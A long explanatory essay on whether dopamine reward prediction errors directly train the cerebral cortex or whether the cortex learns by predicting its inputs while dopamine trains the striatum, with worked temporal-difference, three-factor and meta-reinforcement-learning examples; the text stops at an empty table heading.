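# Does dopamine directly teach the cerebral cortex?

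## Dopamine, prediction errors and the circuits in question

A small population of neurons, most of them in the midbrain, releases the chemical messenger dopamine into many other parts of the brain. Dopamine affects movement, motivation and learning. Since the 1990s, the leading account of its role in learning has been that brief changes in these neurons' firing signal a reward prediction error, roughly the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Most neuroscientists accept that this error trains the striatum, a structure beneath the cerebral cortex that helps select actions. Whether it also trains the cortex is much less settled. One view is that dopamine adjusts synapses (the junctions between neurons) in the cortex much as it does in the striatum. The other is that the cortex learns mostly by predicting its own inputs, and that reward affects it indirectly,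 through circuits that run from the striatum back to the cortex.

### The structures and their dopamine supply

"Cortex" here means the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It includes sensory areas, motor areas and, at the front, the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning. The basal ganglia, a group of nuclei below the cortex, help select actions and, on many accounts, thoughts. Their input structure is the striatum. The dorsal (upper) striatum consists of the caudate nucleus and the putamen in monkeys and humans, and the ventral (lower) striatum includes the nucleus accumbens. Cortical neurons send axons into the striatum, and the basal ganglia send output to the thalamus, deep in the brain, which projects back to the cortex, completing a loop.

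Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, put the number of dopamine neurons in the human brain at about 400,000. Most are in two neighbouring midbrain regions, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area (VTA). Their axons form three main pathways. The nigrostriatal pathway runs from the substantia nigra to the dorsal striatum, and the mesolimbic pathway runs from the VTA to the ventral striatum. The mesocortical pathway runs largely from the VTA to the cortex, especially its frontal areas. Its axons are far sparser in most of the cortex than those of the other two pathways are in the striatum.

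Dopamine acts on two time scales. Phasic dopamine comes in bursts or dips that last about a second or less, while tonic dopamine is the slowly changing background level. According to the review *Predictive Reward Signal of Dopamine Neurons* (Schultz, 1998), a burst sends a short pulse of dopamine to a great many receiving neurons at once and carries information about reward, while the background level keeps those neurons working properly.

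### What the neurons respond to

The evidence came from electrodes placed next to single neurons in awake monkeys. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared such recordings with a learning rule from computer science. In one task, a monkey saw a small light come on, touched a lever and received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the neurons fired their burst after the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing fell below its usual rate exactly when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, although no cue in between marked the time.

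Many dopamine neurons, but not all, respond this way. Schultz's 1998 review drew on samples of 100 to 250 neurons per task. About 75% fired when a monkey's hand touched a hidden morsel of food, and 55 to 70% fired in response to cues that the monkey had learned to associate with reward. Only 14% fired a burst in response to mildly unpleasant events such as a puff of air on the hand. The timing of the reward also affected firing. If the juice came half a second or a second late, firing dipped at the usual time and rose when the juice arrived. Juice that came early produced a burst, with no dip afterwards.

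The firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain can differ from the dopamine release at the ends of their axons. In *Fluorescence detection of dopamine signaling to the primate striatum*, Yan, Amita and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in the striatum of two monkeys with a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it. The monkeys saw pictures that signalled a 100%, 50% or 0% chance of juice. In the front of the putamen, dopamine rose most when juice followed the 50% picture and fell below baseline when it didn't, as a prediction error should. In the head of the caudate nucleus, dopamine varied with the pictures but hardly changed with the outcome. The two regions received their dopamine from separate sets of neurons in the substantia nigra. The study was small, with two animals and seven or eight sessions per region. Still, if two neighbouring parts of the striatum receive different signals,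 the signal in the cortex can't be inferred from midbrain recordings.

### The error as a formula

An effect called blocking gave psychologists a reason to propose an error signal before anyone had recorded one. In a blocking experiment, a rat first learns that a light precedes food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light. Food follows the pair every time, yet the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food completely, so there is no error to learn from.

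The temporal-difference algorithm, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, turns the idea into a rule that works from moment to moment. It assigns to each moment a value, V: the sum of all the rewards still to come in the trial, with later rewards counting for less. The prediction error, δ, is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received on the step from one moment to the next, V(now) is the value expected before that step, V(next) is the value expected after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The learner then corrects the earlier estimate by a fraction α of the error, so V(now) becomes V(now) + αδ. Each estimate serves as a check on the one before, so the learner can judge its predictions without waiting for the trial to end.

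Suppose each trial has a light, then a pause, then juice worth 1, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and all values starting at zero. The light comes at random times, so the value just before it stays at zero. On trial 1 the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On trial 2 the juice produces a smaller error, 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The step from light to pause now also produces an error, 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, even though no reward has come yet, because the pause now has value. That error gives the light some value, so from trial 3 onwards the light produces an error when it appears.

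| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when juice is due | Value of light afterwards | Value of pause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Next trial, juice omitted | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

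The columns for the light and the juice reproduce the recordings. The burst at the juice shrinks, a burst at the light grows, and omitting the juice produces a negative error when it was due. If the juice returns on the next trial, it is partly surprising again, with an error of 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the fully learned burst at the light would be 0.81, because juice two steps away is discounted. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so Schultz and colleagues treated the firing rate as δ plus a constant baseline, which allows a negative error to appear as a dip below baseline.

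The simple formula gets one detail wrong when juice comes early. It still predicts juice at the usual time, and so predicts a dip in firing when none arrives, but the neurons show no such dip. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, describe a corrected version in which the animal infers which phase of the task it is in. Once the juice has come, the animal concludes that the wait is over and stops expecting more.

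A match between firing and a formula does not prove that the firing causes learning. Starkweather and Uchida review experiments that tested this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment but switched on dopamine neurons in the VTA at the moment of the fully predicted reward. The animals then learned about the added cue, as if the reward had surprised them. Parker and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons in mice at the moment of the outcome, and the mice tended to turn away from the lever they had just pressed. Both results fit an error signal that can be positive or negative. Neither shows where the learning took place, because VTA neurons project to both the ventral striatum and the frontal cortex, and switching on their cell bodies may release dopamine in both.

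Researchers also dispute the prediction-error account itself. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that mice learned a cue in about nine trials instead of 94 when trials were ten times further apart. Standard temporal-difference models do not predict this result, and they argue that dopamine helps an animal work backwards from a reward to its cause. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found a different complication in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*. Dopamine release in their rats also followed errors in predicting neutral cues that had no connection with reward.

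### How a broadcast signal can change the right synapses

Schultz and colleagues reasoned that to use the temporal-difference rule, a brain needs a measure of reward, a measure of how the prediction is changing, and a place where the two are added. It also needs to deliver the result to the areas that make the prediction, in a way that controls change there. The midbrain may well meet the first three requirements, but delivery depends on the receiving area, and the striatum and cortex could differ in this respect. In the arrangement that Starkweather and Uchida sketch, the cortex may supply a description of the current situation, while the synapses from cortex to striatum may store how much reward each feature of it predicts. If that is right, the prediction error can drive learning by changing those synapses, without changing any within the cortex.

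The way dopamine is delivered makes credit assignment difficult, meaning it is hard to work out which of many synapses contributed to an outcome. Every synapse within reach gets the same pulse of dopamine. The pulse also arrives late, because neurons fire on a scale of milliseconds, while a reward may follow the act that earned it by a second or more.

Theorists have an answer to both difficulties in the three-factor rule, which Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write in two steps. Older rules, called Hebbian after the psychologist Donald Hebb, need two factors to change a synapse: activity in the sending neuron and activity in the receiving one. In the three-factor rule the coincidence of those two leaves only a short-lived mark on the synapse, the eligibility trace, e:

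de/dt = η f(x) g(y) − e/τ

The terms f(x) and g(y) stand for the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, η is a learning rate, and τ is the time the trace takes to fade. The strength of the synapse, w, changes only if a third factor, M, arrives while the trace is still there:

dw/dt = e × M

When M is zero, the trace fades and the synapse doesn't change. When M is positive, a synapse with a trace strengthens in proportion to M, and when M is negative, it weakens. A synapse without a trace doesn't change whatever the value of M, so a signal that reaches every synapse can still change only some of them. Phasic dopamine is the obvious candidate for M in learning from reward, though noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine could play the same role elsewhere.

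Gerstner and colleagues illustrate why the length of the trace matters with a baby who grasps at a bottle of milk three times and succeeds on the third try. If the trace lasts much less than a second, it is gone before the milk arrives. If it lasts much longer, the two failed attempts get almost as much credit as the successful one. They therefore expected the trace to last between 0.2 and 2 seconds for simple actions. They also describe a more powerful family of rules in which each neuron receives its own error. A single shared error can indicate whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, but not which part of a picture or sentence the network got wrong. A cortex that learned by predicting its inputs would need those more detailed errors.

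Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, measured the timing directly in neurons of the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. They released glutamate, the transmitter that axons from the cortex use, next to a single dendritic spine, the tiny knob on which such a synapse sits. Immediately afterwards they made the receiving neuron fire three times, and they repeated this pairing ten times within a second. Separately, they used light to activate the dopamine fibres for about a third of a second. After 15 rounds the spine had grown, a sign of a stronger synapse, but only if the dopamine began 0.3 to 2 seconds after the glutamate. Dopamine that started a second before the pairing, or five seconds after its start, had no effect. *Dopamine actions on the dendritic spines for reward and aversive learning*,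 a conference report from the same laboratory (Kasai, Iino and colleagues), adds that dopamine firing at its ordinary background rate did not make the spines grow either.

Shindou, Shindou and colleagues (2018), in *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*, were not fully persuaded that that experiment proved a trace survives once the synapse has gone quiet. The pairing lasted a second, and they thought the effective dopamine had overlapped with it. Gerstner and colleagues, however, interpret the same data as showing some strengthening with dopamine a full second after the pairing had ended. In their own experiment, on slices of mouse striatum, Shindou and colleagues paired one input with three spikes, 60 times at ten-second intervals. They used a flash of light to release dopamine either two seconds before each pairing, at the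 same time, two seconds after or four seconds after.

Without dopamine, the pairing weakened the synapses by about a third. Dopamine two seconds after the pairing cancelled the weakening, but at the other three times it made no difference. When a drug blocked the weakening, dopamine strengthened the synapses by 27%, again only at two seconds. That last comparison used four to seven cells per group, so the edges of the window are uncertain. The two laboratories also disagree about dopamine that coincides with the pairing, which worked best in one experiment and not at all in the other. They agree that dopamine within a second or two of synaptic activity can strengthen a striatal synapse, and that dopamine much earlier or later cannot.

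### Teaching, permitting and four tests

Most older experiments on the striatum bathed the tissue in a constant level of dopamine. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, point out that such work leaves two possibilities open. Dopamine might be permissive, allowing normal learning above some threshold and none below it, without determining what the animal learns. Or the amount of dopamine might determine how much synapses change, and perhaps even in which direction. Dopamine would be a teaching signal in the full sense, one that sets both the size and direction of synaptic changes, only in the second case.

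A child's piano lessons need a caretaker to unlock the practice room and a teacher to correct wrong notes. The child makes no progress if either is absent, but only the teacher's part depends on what the child played. Similarly, if dopamine is permissive, a synapse with a fresh eligibility trace strengthens by the same amount, say 0.1, whether the reward was a large surprise, a small one or none, as long as enough dopamine is present. If dopamine teaches, the change depends on the prediction error, so an error of 1 strengthens the synapse by 0.1, an error of 0.5 strengthens it by 0.05, and an error of −1 weakens it by 0.1. Removing dopamine entirely stops learning in both cases.

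The distinction matters in practice because the most common experiment is to remove dopamine. Schultz himself judged in 1998 that most of the deficits that follow dopamine loss are hard to explain by a missing reward signal and may reflect the loss of dopamine's general enabling role.

A teaching signal for the cortex would have to pass four tests:

1. It arrives. Dopamine reaches the cortical synapses that change, in sufficient quantity and fast enough to belong to a particular event.
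2. It carries an error. Dopamine in the cortex rises when things turn out better than expected and falls when they turn out worse, and does not simply follow novelty, effort or stress.
3. Its timing and sign steer synaptic change. A burst shortly after activity at a synapse has an effect that the same burst much earlier or later does not have, and a dip pushes the synapse the other way.
4. Learning fails without it. An animal that loses dopamine in the relevant part of the cortex, while its striatum keeps a normal supply, no longer learns what it otherwise would.

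The striatum meets these standards fairly well, though the evidence is incomplete. Dopamine axons are plentiful there, and release in at least part of the putamen follows the error in both directions. The slice experiments establish a time window for bursts. The evidence for dips is less direct. Frémaux and Gerstner cite a summary of many earlier experiments in which high dopamine strengthened synapses from cortex to striatum and low dopamine weakened them, while intermediate levels and a complete absence did neither. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food. However, drugs given to the whole animal reach the cortex as well as the striatum, and the result would look the same if dopamine were only permissive.

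## The case that dopamine trains the cortex directly

The idea that dopamine trains the cortex is as old as the prediction-error account. In *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) proposed that rises and falls in dopamine carry reward prediction errors to targets both in the cortex and below it. A year later, two of them and Schultz published the better-known comparison of this account with recordings from monkeys.

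### One error for many targets

They reasoned that an error signal must spread widely enough to correct predictions that start from any of the senses. An animal can learn to expect food from a sight, a sound or a smell, and different parts of the cortex represent each of these. A small group of neurons whose axons branch through much of the forebrain is well suited to sending such a signal.

In the model, a single unit represents the dopamine neurons. Many cortical areas feed into it, each through its own weight, and a separate input carries the reward. The unit computes the temporal-difference error and sends it everywhere. Each weight changes in proportion to both the error and the activity of its input a moment earlier.

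Montague and colleagues were much less definite about where these weights are. They allowed that the weights could change anywhere within the cortex or along the pathways from the cortex to the dopamine neurons, and they named the nucleus accumbens and the amygdala as candidates. In their simulation of a card game, the same error also immediately made the current choice more or less likely, by changing how noisy the receiving neurons were. Dopamine in the cortex could therefore affect an animal's current behavior without changing what it learns.

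Schultz's 1998 review describes the dopamine response as a nearly simultaneous wave of activity that travels from the midbrain to probably every neuron in the striatum and many in the frontal cortex. It also gives an anatomical reason to expect similar learning in both places. In the striatum, an axon from the cortex and a dopamine axon often contact the same dendritic spine, which suits a three-factor learning rule. Spines in the cortex can have the same pair of contacts.

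Even so, the learning schemes that Schultz worked out in detail all change the synapses from cortex to striatum. Schultz also mentioned that dopamine might briefly boost transmission in the striatum, with the lasting changes happening further along the circuit, perhaps in the cortex. Reward would then change the cortex without dopamine acting there.

### Slow learning that produces fast learning

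The most detailed theory of what dopamine might teach the cortex came two decades later, in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). Neurons in the prefrontal cortex track recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option, as if the region ran its own reinforcement-learning algorithm. Wang and Kurth-Nelson asked why a brain that already learns from reward through dopamine would need a second system to do the same. They proposed that learning through dopamine creates the second learning system, a process they call meta-reinforcement learning.

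The theory has three premises. First, the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it form a recurrent network. The units in such a network feed back onto one another, so their activity can carry information from one trial to the next. Second, dopamine delivers a reward prediction error that slowly adjusts the network's connections. Third, the animal faces a long series of related tasks.

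A toy network with a single neuron shows how a network can learn through changes in its activity while its connections stay fixed. The neuron's activity, h, biases an animal toward the right-hand lever when positive and the left-hand lever when negative. After each trial, h becomes 0.8h + 0.2e, where e is +1 if the outcome favoured the right (the right lever gave a reward, or the left one didn't) and −1 if it favoured the left. Starting from h = 0, the animal tries the left lever and gets no reward, so h rises to 0.2. It switches to the right lever and gets a reward, which raises h to 0.36, and another reward raises it to 0.49. Then the right lever gives no reward on one trial, and h drops to 0.19.

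The preference changes with the rewards from trial to trial, but the numbers 0.8 and 0.2, which represent the connections, stay the same. In this theory, dopamine adjusts those numbers to good values over many tasks. For example, if the levers often swapped places, 0.5 and 0.5 would work better because they would give old outcomes less weight.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson did this with a full network. In each problem, the network chose repeatedly between two levers with hidden chances of paying out, which changed from one problem to the next. After training it on many problems, they froze all its connections and gave it new problems. It tried both levers and settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such problems. They trained another version on pairs of levers whose chances always added up to 1. That version found the better lever faster, because a failure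 on one lever was now evidence for the other.

Several of their simulations reproduced results from animals and people. People revise their estimates faster when payoffs are unstable, and so did the network with its connections frozen. Its activity revised estimates at a rate orders of magnitude higher than the learning rate of 0.00005 that had been used to train its connections. Harry Harlow gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and replaced the pair after six trials. With enough practice, the monkeys needed only one trial to work out which object to choose. Of 50 networks trained on a version of this task, 14 reached the top level of performance, and they also needed only one trial.

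The theory also explains why dopamine neurons' responses seem to reflect the rules of a task. In one experiment with monkeys, only one of two targets gave juice at any time, and which one did so sometimes switched. Once a monkey had found that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other, before the monkey had any new experience of it. In the simulation, this happens because the prediction used to calculate the error comes from the prefrontal network, which has learned that the targets switch roles.

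The theory is less clear about whether dopamine has to act in the cortex. The paper's "prefrontal network" includes parts of the striatum and thalamus as well as the prefrontal cortex, and the simulations treat them all as one block of interconnected units. A summary for general readers from DeepMind, the AI company where the work was done, was narrower and placed dopamine's role "specifically within the prefrontal cortex area". The paper also describes an established view in which dopamine trains only the striatum, which controls what information enters the prefrontal cortex. Wang and Kurth-Nelson left repeating their results with that arrangement to future work, and they listed the roles of the three dopamine pathways as an open question. The theory could therefore be right about slow and fast learning even if dopamine trains synapses only in the striatum.

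### Tests of the theory

Some of the theory's main claims have since held up in animals. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) studied the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, whose neurons carry information about value. The researchers trained mice to lick one of two spouts for water. One spout was more likely to give water than the other (60% against 10%, or 52.5% against 17.5%), and the probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at following the changes.

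To test whether this improvement depended on synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, Hattori and colleagues gave neurons there a light-activated protein that blocks CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need to strengthen. They switched on the light for three seconds after every choice in 30 sessions. The five treated mice learned more slowly than five controls. In a second group, which had already mastered the task, the same treatment made no detectable difference. However, silencing the region's activity largely stopped expert mice from using recent rewards to guide their choices. So the slow improvement depended on synaptic change in the region, while expert performance depended on its activity, as the theory predicts.

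This experiment tested the role of plasticity, though, not dopamine. CaMKII helps synapses strengthen regardless of which signal guides the change, so blocking it would also slow learning in a cortex that learned only by predicting its inputs. To show that dopamine is involved, an experimenter would have to block dopamine in the orbitofrontal cortex alone during training.

In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) tracked such learning in the firing of neurons. Four rats searched a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. If a rat stayed in one patch, the chance of reward at a port fell by 80% on the next visit, and it recovered only after the rat went elsewhere. Early in training, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex moved in opposite directions after a reward and after a failure. Later, it moved towards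 leaving the patch after either outcome, as expected if the network had learned that patches run out. This is good evidence that experience changes how the prefrontal cortex learns from reward, but such recordings can't identify the signal that caused the change.

Experiments that do manipulate dopamine are also hard to interpret. The prefrontal network needs information about recent rewards, which could come from the taste of juice or, in a second version of the theory, from dopamine itself. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson fed the prediction error into the network as an input, artificially raising or lowering it changed the network's later choices even though its connections were frozen. An animal's next choice may therefore change after a burst of dopamine without any change in its synapses.

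*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) found no such change in mice. Rewards in a two-step task strongly influenced the mice's next choices, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome did not affect later choices. This is evidence against dopamine as the source of the network's reward information, at least in that task. The result is still compatible with slow training by dopamine, which would have taken place over the preceding weeks.

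### Errors about events without value

Geoffrey Schoenbaum, Melissa Sharpe and their colleagues have proposed that dopamine signals errors in predicting many kinds of events, not just reward. If so, it could train a model of the world, meaning knowledge of what leads to what, as well as preferences for rewarded actions. That would make it more plausible that dopamine trains the areas of cortex that process sights and sounds.

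In 2017, Sharpe, Schoenbaum and colleagues reported a blocking experiment with neutral cues. Their rats first learned that cue A led to cue X, and were then given A and C together, again followed by X. Normally, A would block learning about C. But when the experimenters activated dopamine neurons as X appeared, the rats learned that C led to X. The evidence was that, after X had been paired with food, the rats looked for food when they heard C. In a related test, inhibiting the neurons weakened this kind of learning.

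These results still fit a permissive role, since a burst of dopamine might only allow the cortex, or some other region, to store a connection it had detected independently. Costa and colleagues tested whether natural dopamine release varies with the prediction error. Fourteen rats heard cue A followed by B and cue C followed by D, with no food involved. At first, dopamine peaked after all four cues. With repetition, the peaks shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could now predict, than for A and C.

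Novelty alone can't explain the difference, because all the cues became familiar at the same rate. Two more groups of rats helped rule out other explanations. In five rats, the experimenters reversed the order of the cues, and dopamine immediately rose again after B and D, which now had no cue before them. In six others, they swapped the pairings, so that A led to D and C led to B. B and D still followed another cue, but not their original partner, and dopamine rose again over several seconds.

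All these measurements came from the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum. They show that an error about neutral events reaches parts of the striatum, but they don't show what reaches the cortex. Costa and colleagues did find that the cortex influences dopamine. After B had been paired with food, silencing the lateral orbitofrontal cortex stopped rats from inferring that A might also lead to food, and it lowered the dopamine response to A in the nucleus accumbens. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had made a similar prediction, that dopamine signals would no longer reflect the structure of the task if the prefrontal network stopped working. The result only partly matches that prediction, because in rats with a working orbitofrontal cortex the dopamine response to A was no larger than the response to C, which had no link to food.

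An error-like signal also doesn't have to work as a teaching signal. Costa and colleagues call dopamine a general teaching signal, but they also write that the errors need not be both positive and negative, or all alike. If the signal only rises when something unexpected happens, it could set how much a synapse changes, but something else would have to determine the direction of the change and what is learned. A rat that hears D when it expected B needs to learn about D in particular, but any other surprise of that size would produce the same burst of dopamine.

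### One number and many synapses

That difficulty is part of a more general objection to training the cortex with a single broadcast error. Neither the error nor an eligibility trace identifies which of the recently active synapses helped.

The 1996 model avoids the problem because each of its weights acts directly on the prediction. If the prediction is V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, a small increase in w₁ raises V by x₁ times that amount, so each synapse can change correctly using only its own input and the shared error. Synapses from cortex to striatum may work similarly. In a cortical network with many stages and loops, however, a synapse's effect on the outcome depends on all the connections downstream, and the synapse has no local measure of these.

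Such a network can still learn from a broadcast error by trying random variations, but this becomes slow as the network grows. Suppose that on each trial every neuron randomly fires slightly more (+1) or slightly less (−1) than usual. Each +1 raises the reward by 1, and each −1 lowers it by 1, so the error is the sum of all the variations. Each neuron multiplies the error by its own variation and adjusts its usual firing in proportion to the result. Since more firing always brings more reward, every neuron should increase its usual firing.

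With one neuron, the rule works perfectly, because both (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) give +1. With three neurons whose variations are +1, −1 and −1, the error is −1, so the first neuron gets (−1) × (+1) = −1. It adjusts downwards even though it raised the reward, because the other two together lowered the reward by more. In general, each neuron's result is 1 from its own effect, plus random noise from all the others.

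| Neurons | Effect of the neuron itself | Typical size of the noise | Trials on which the neuron adjusts the wrong way | Trials needed to average the noise down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 25% | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 10 | 46% | 100 |
| 10,001 | 1 | 100 | 49.6% | 10,000 |

The noise grows with the square root of the number of other neurons, so the number of trials needed to average it out grows in proportion to the number of those neurons. The example is a difficult case because every neuron varies independently and all of them matter equally. Learning would be faster if only a few neurons varied at a time. But the cortex has billions of neurons, and an animal often has only a few dozen trials to learn from.

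The simulations of meta-reinforcement learning don't resolve the objection, because the simulated networks learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards through the connections to calculate a separate correction for each weight. Hattori and colleagues, who used it in their own version, describe it as nonbiological. The simulations show what a recurrent network can do once it is well trained, but not that a dopamine broadcast could train it.

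Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, argues in *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* that some brain areas get a separate dopamine signal for each of their outputs, rather than one signal shared by all of them. Byrnes proposes this for parts of the amygdala and the agranular medial prefrontal cortex, which lacks a distinct layer of small "granule" cells. One circuit there might learn when to trigger salivation. If a mouthful of salt arrives unexpectedly, the brainstem can determine in hindsight that salivation should have started earlier and send a correction to that circuit alone. This is supervised learning, in which the error specifies what the output should have been, whereas a reward only indicates how good the result was.

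The best evidence for the proposal comes from the fruit fly's mushroom body, a brain structure whose output neurons learn from smells and other cues. Each output neuron has more or less its own dopamine signal. One of these neurons triggers an alerting response to a smell, and its dopamine signal seems to indicate that no alarm was needed, so the fly gradually stops reacting to familiar smells. For mammals, Byrnes called the evidence indirect and the case not especially solid. A companion post assigned these kinds of learning to particular brain circuits, but Byrnes later added a warning that nearly all of its neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong. Byrnes still mostly defends the general reasons a brain would benefit from several separate teaching signals.

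Even in its original form, the proposal covers only a small part of the cortex. In the discussion below *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, Byrnes says that sensory areas don't really need dopamine to learn. They have to predict a very large and growing number of features, far more than a fixed set of dopamine neurons could correct one by one. Byrnes suggests that decision-making areas might do their ordinary learning of sequences and categories only when dopamine signals that things went well. Dopamine would then select which episodes the cortex learns from, and the cortex would work out what to store.

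In 2005, Pieter Roelfsema and Arjen van Ooyen proposed a different solution, attention-gated reinforcement learning, which keeps the single broadcast error. When the network chooses an action, the unit for that action sends activity through feedback connections to the neurons that drove it. The neurons that contributed most get the strongest feedback, and only synapses onto neurons that get feedback can change. In later versions by Roelfsema and colleagues, the feedback leaves a tag on the synapse, much like an eligibility trace.

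Suppose two neurons are equally active, and their connections to the chosen action have strengths of 0.8 and 0.1. The action turns out better than expected, with an error of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. If dopamine simply broadcast the error, the active synapses onto both neurons would strengthen by 0.1. With feedback, those onto the first neuron strengthen by 0.08 and those onto the second by 0.01. Dopamine remains a teaching signal because the error still sets the direction and scale of the change, while the feedback determines where it happens. In simulations of classification tasks, Roelfsema and van Ooyen found that combining the two signals worked about as efficiently as supervised learning.

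The scheme requires the cortex to develop and maintain feedback connections whose strengths roughly match those of the forward connections. It also assigns credit only for the action the animal took, so it is best suited to learning decisions, and categories that affect whether the animal gets a reward. It helps much less with learning the many regularities in sights and sounds that have never affected reward.

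## The case that cortex learns by prediction and reward acts through the basal ganglia

Most regularities in sights and sounds have no effect on reward, yet animals learn many of them. This kind of learning motivates the rival to direct dopamine training, the view that the cortex learns by modelling its own inputs, without a reward signal. On this view, dopamine trains the striatum, whose output then influences the cortex. The best-known version of the view is in Doya's *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?* (1999).

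### Three structures and three kinds of learning

Neuroscientists traditionally assigned control of movement to the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. By the late 1990s, both seemed to take part in perception and thought as well. Doya therefore proposed classifying brain structures by how they learn instead of by what they do.

In supervised learning, which Doya assigned to the cerebellum, the learner gets a separate error for each of its outputs. Each Purkinje cell in the cerebellum receives about 200,000 inputs with information about the senses and planned movements, plus a single "climbing fibre" that signals errors in movement. In reinforcement learning, which Doya assigned to the basal ganglia, the learner gets only one number, the reward. In unsupervised learning, which he assigned to the cortex, the learner gets no teaching signal and has to find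 patterns in its inputs. Doya, Kimura and Kawato (2001), in *Neural Mechanisms of Learning and Control*, added that a climbing fibre can indicate the direction and size of an error in eye movement, while the dopamine fibres to the striatum carry a single global value.

The difference shows in the equations. Doya's example of a rule for the cortex describes a network whose outputs should contain enough information to reconstruct its inputs:

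Δwᵢⱼ ∝ yᵢ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the activity of input j, yᵢ is the activity of output neuron i, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. x̂ⱼ is the network's reconstruction of input j, which is the sum of all the outputs, each multiplied by its connection to that input. Multiplying out the bracket gives two parts. The first, yᵢxⱼ, is Hebbian and strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The second, −yᵢx̂ⱼ, weakens connections and so stops them from growing without limit.

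Doya's rule for learning values in the basal ganglia is

Δvⱼ ∝ δ xⱼ

where vⱼ is the value that input j contributes and δ is the reward prediction error. The rule for learning actions also contains δ, multiplied by the input and by how far the action's output departed from its average. The cortical rule has no δ and no other term for reward.

An output neuron might have an activity of 1 and a connection of 0.5 to each of two inputs, only the first of which is active. The reconstruction is 0.5 for both inputs, so the errors are +0.5 and −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the connections change to 0.55 and 0.45. These changes are the same whether or not the animal then gets juice, whereas the change in a striatal synapse would depend on the reward prediction error.

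In Doya's scheme, the cortex learns a compact description of the situation, and the basal ganglia use it to learn how much reward to expect and what to do. As evidence, Doya pointed out that cortical neurons' responses depend heavily on what an animal has seen and heard, and that cortical synapses strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together. These findings fit a learning rule that doesn't use reward, but they don't rule out a third factor that happened to be present in the experiments.

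Later work has made this division less strict. Caligiore, Miall and colleagues (2019), in *The super-learning hypothesis*, accept that the three structures are somewhat specialized but argue that different kinds of learning can also change the same synapses. In their account, dopamine and other neuromodulators adjust the balance between these kinds of learning. They also describe how one structure could affect learning in another without sharing its teaching signal. If the basal ganglia drive neurons in the cortex, they change the activity that the cortex's own learning depends on. The most detailed theories of how reward could indirectly reach the cortex rely on this effect.

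### Prediction as a source of detailed errors

Doya's rule reconstructs the current input. More recent versions of the idea usually have the network predict the next input instead. This is self-supervised learning, so called because the network's own input, a moment later, supplies the correct answer. In the simplest case, a single layer predicts each input from all the current ones:

pᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(now)

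It then compares the prediction with what arrives, and changes each connection in proportion to the mismatch:

eᵢ = xᵢ(next) − pᵢ

Δwᵢⱼ = α eᵢ xⱼ(now)

This rule multiplies an error by an input, like the supervised rule that Doya assigned to the cerebellum, but it needs no separate teaching signal. Each change moves the prediction closer to what happened, and every input has its own error.

Suppose a layer has three inputs, which respond to lightning, thunder and rain. Its connections from lightning predict thunder at 0.2 and rain at 0.6. Several dry storms then occur, in which lightning is followed by thunder but no rain. With α = 0.5, the predictions change as follows.

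| Dry storm | Thunder predicted | Error for thunder | Rain predicted | Error for rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
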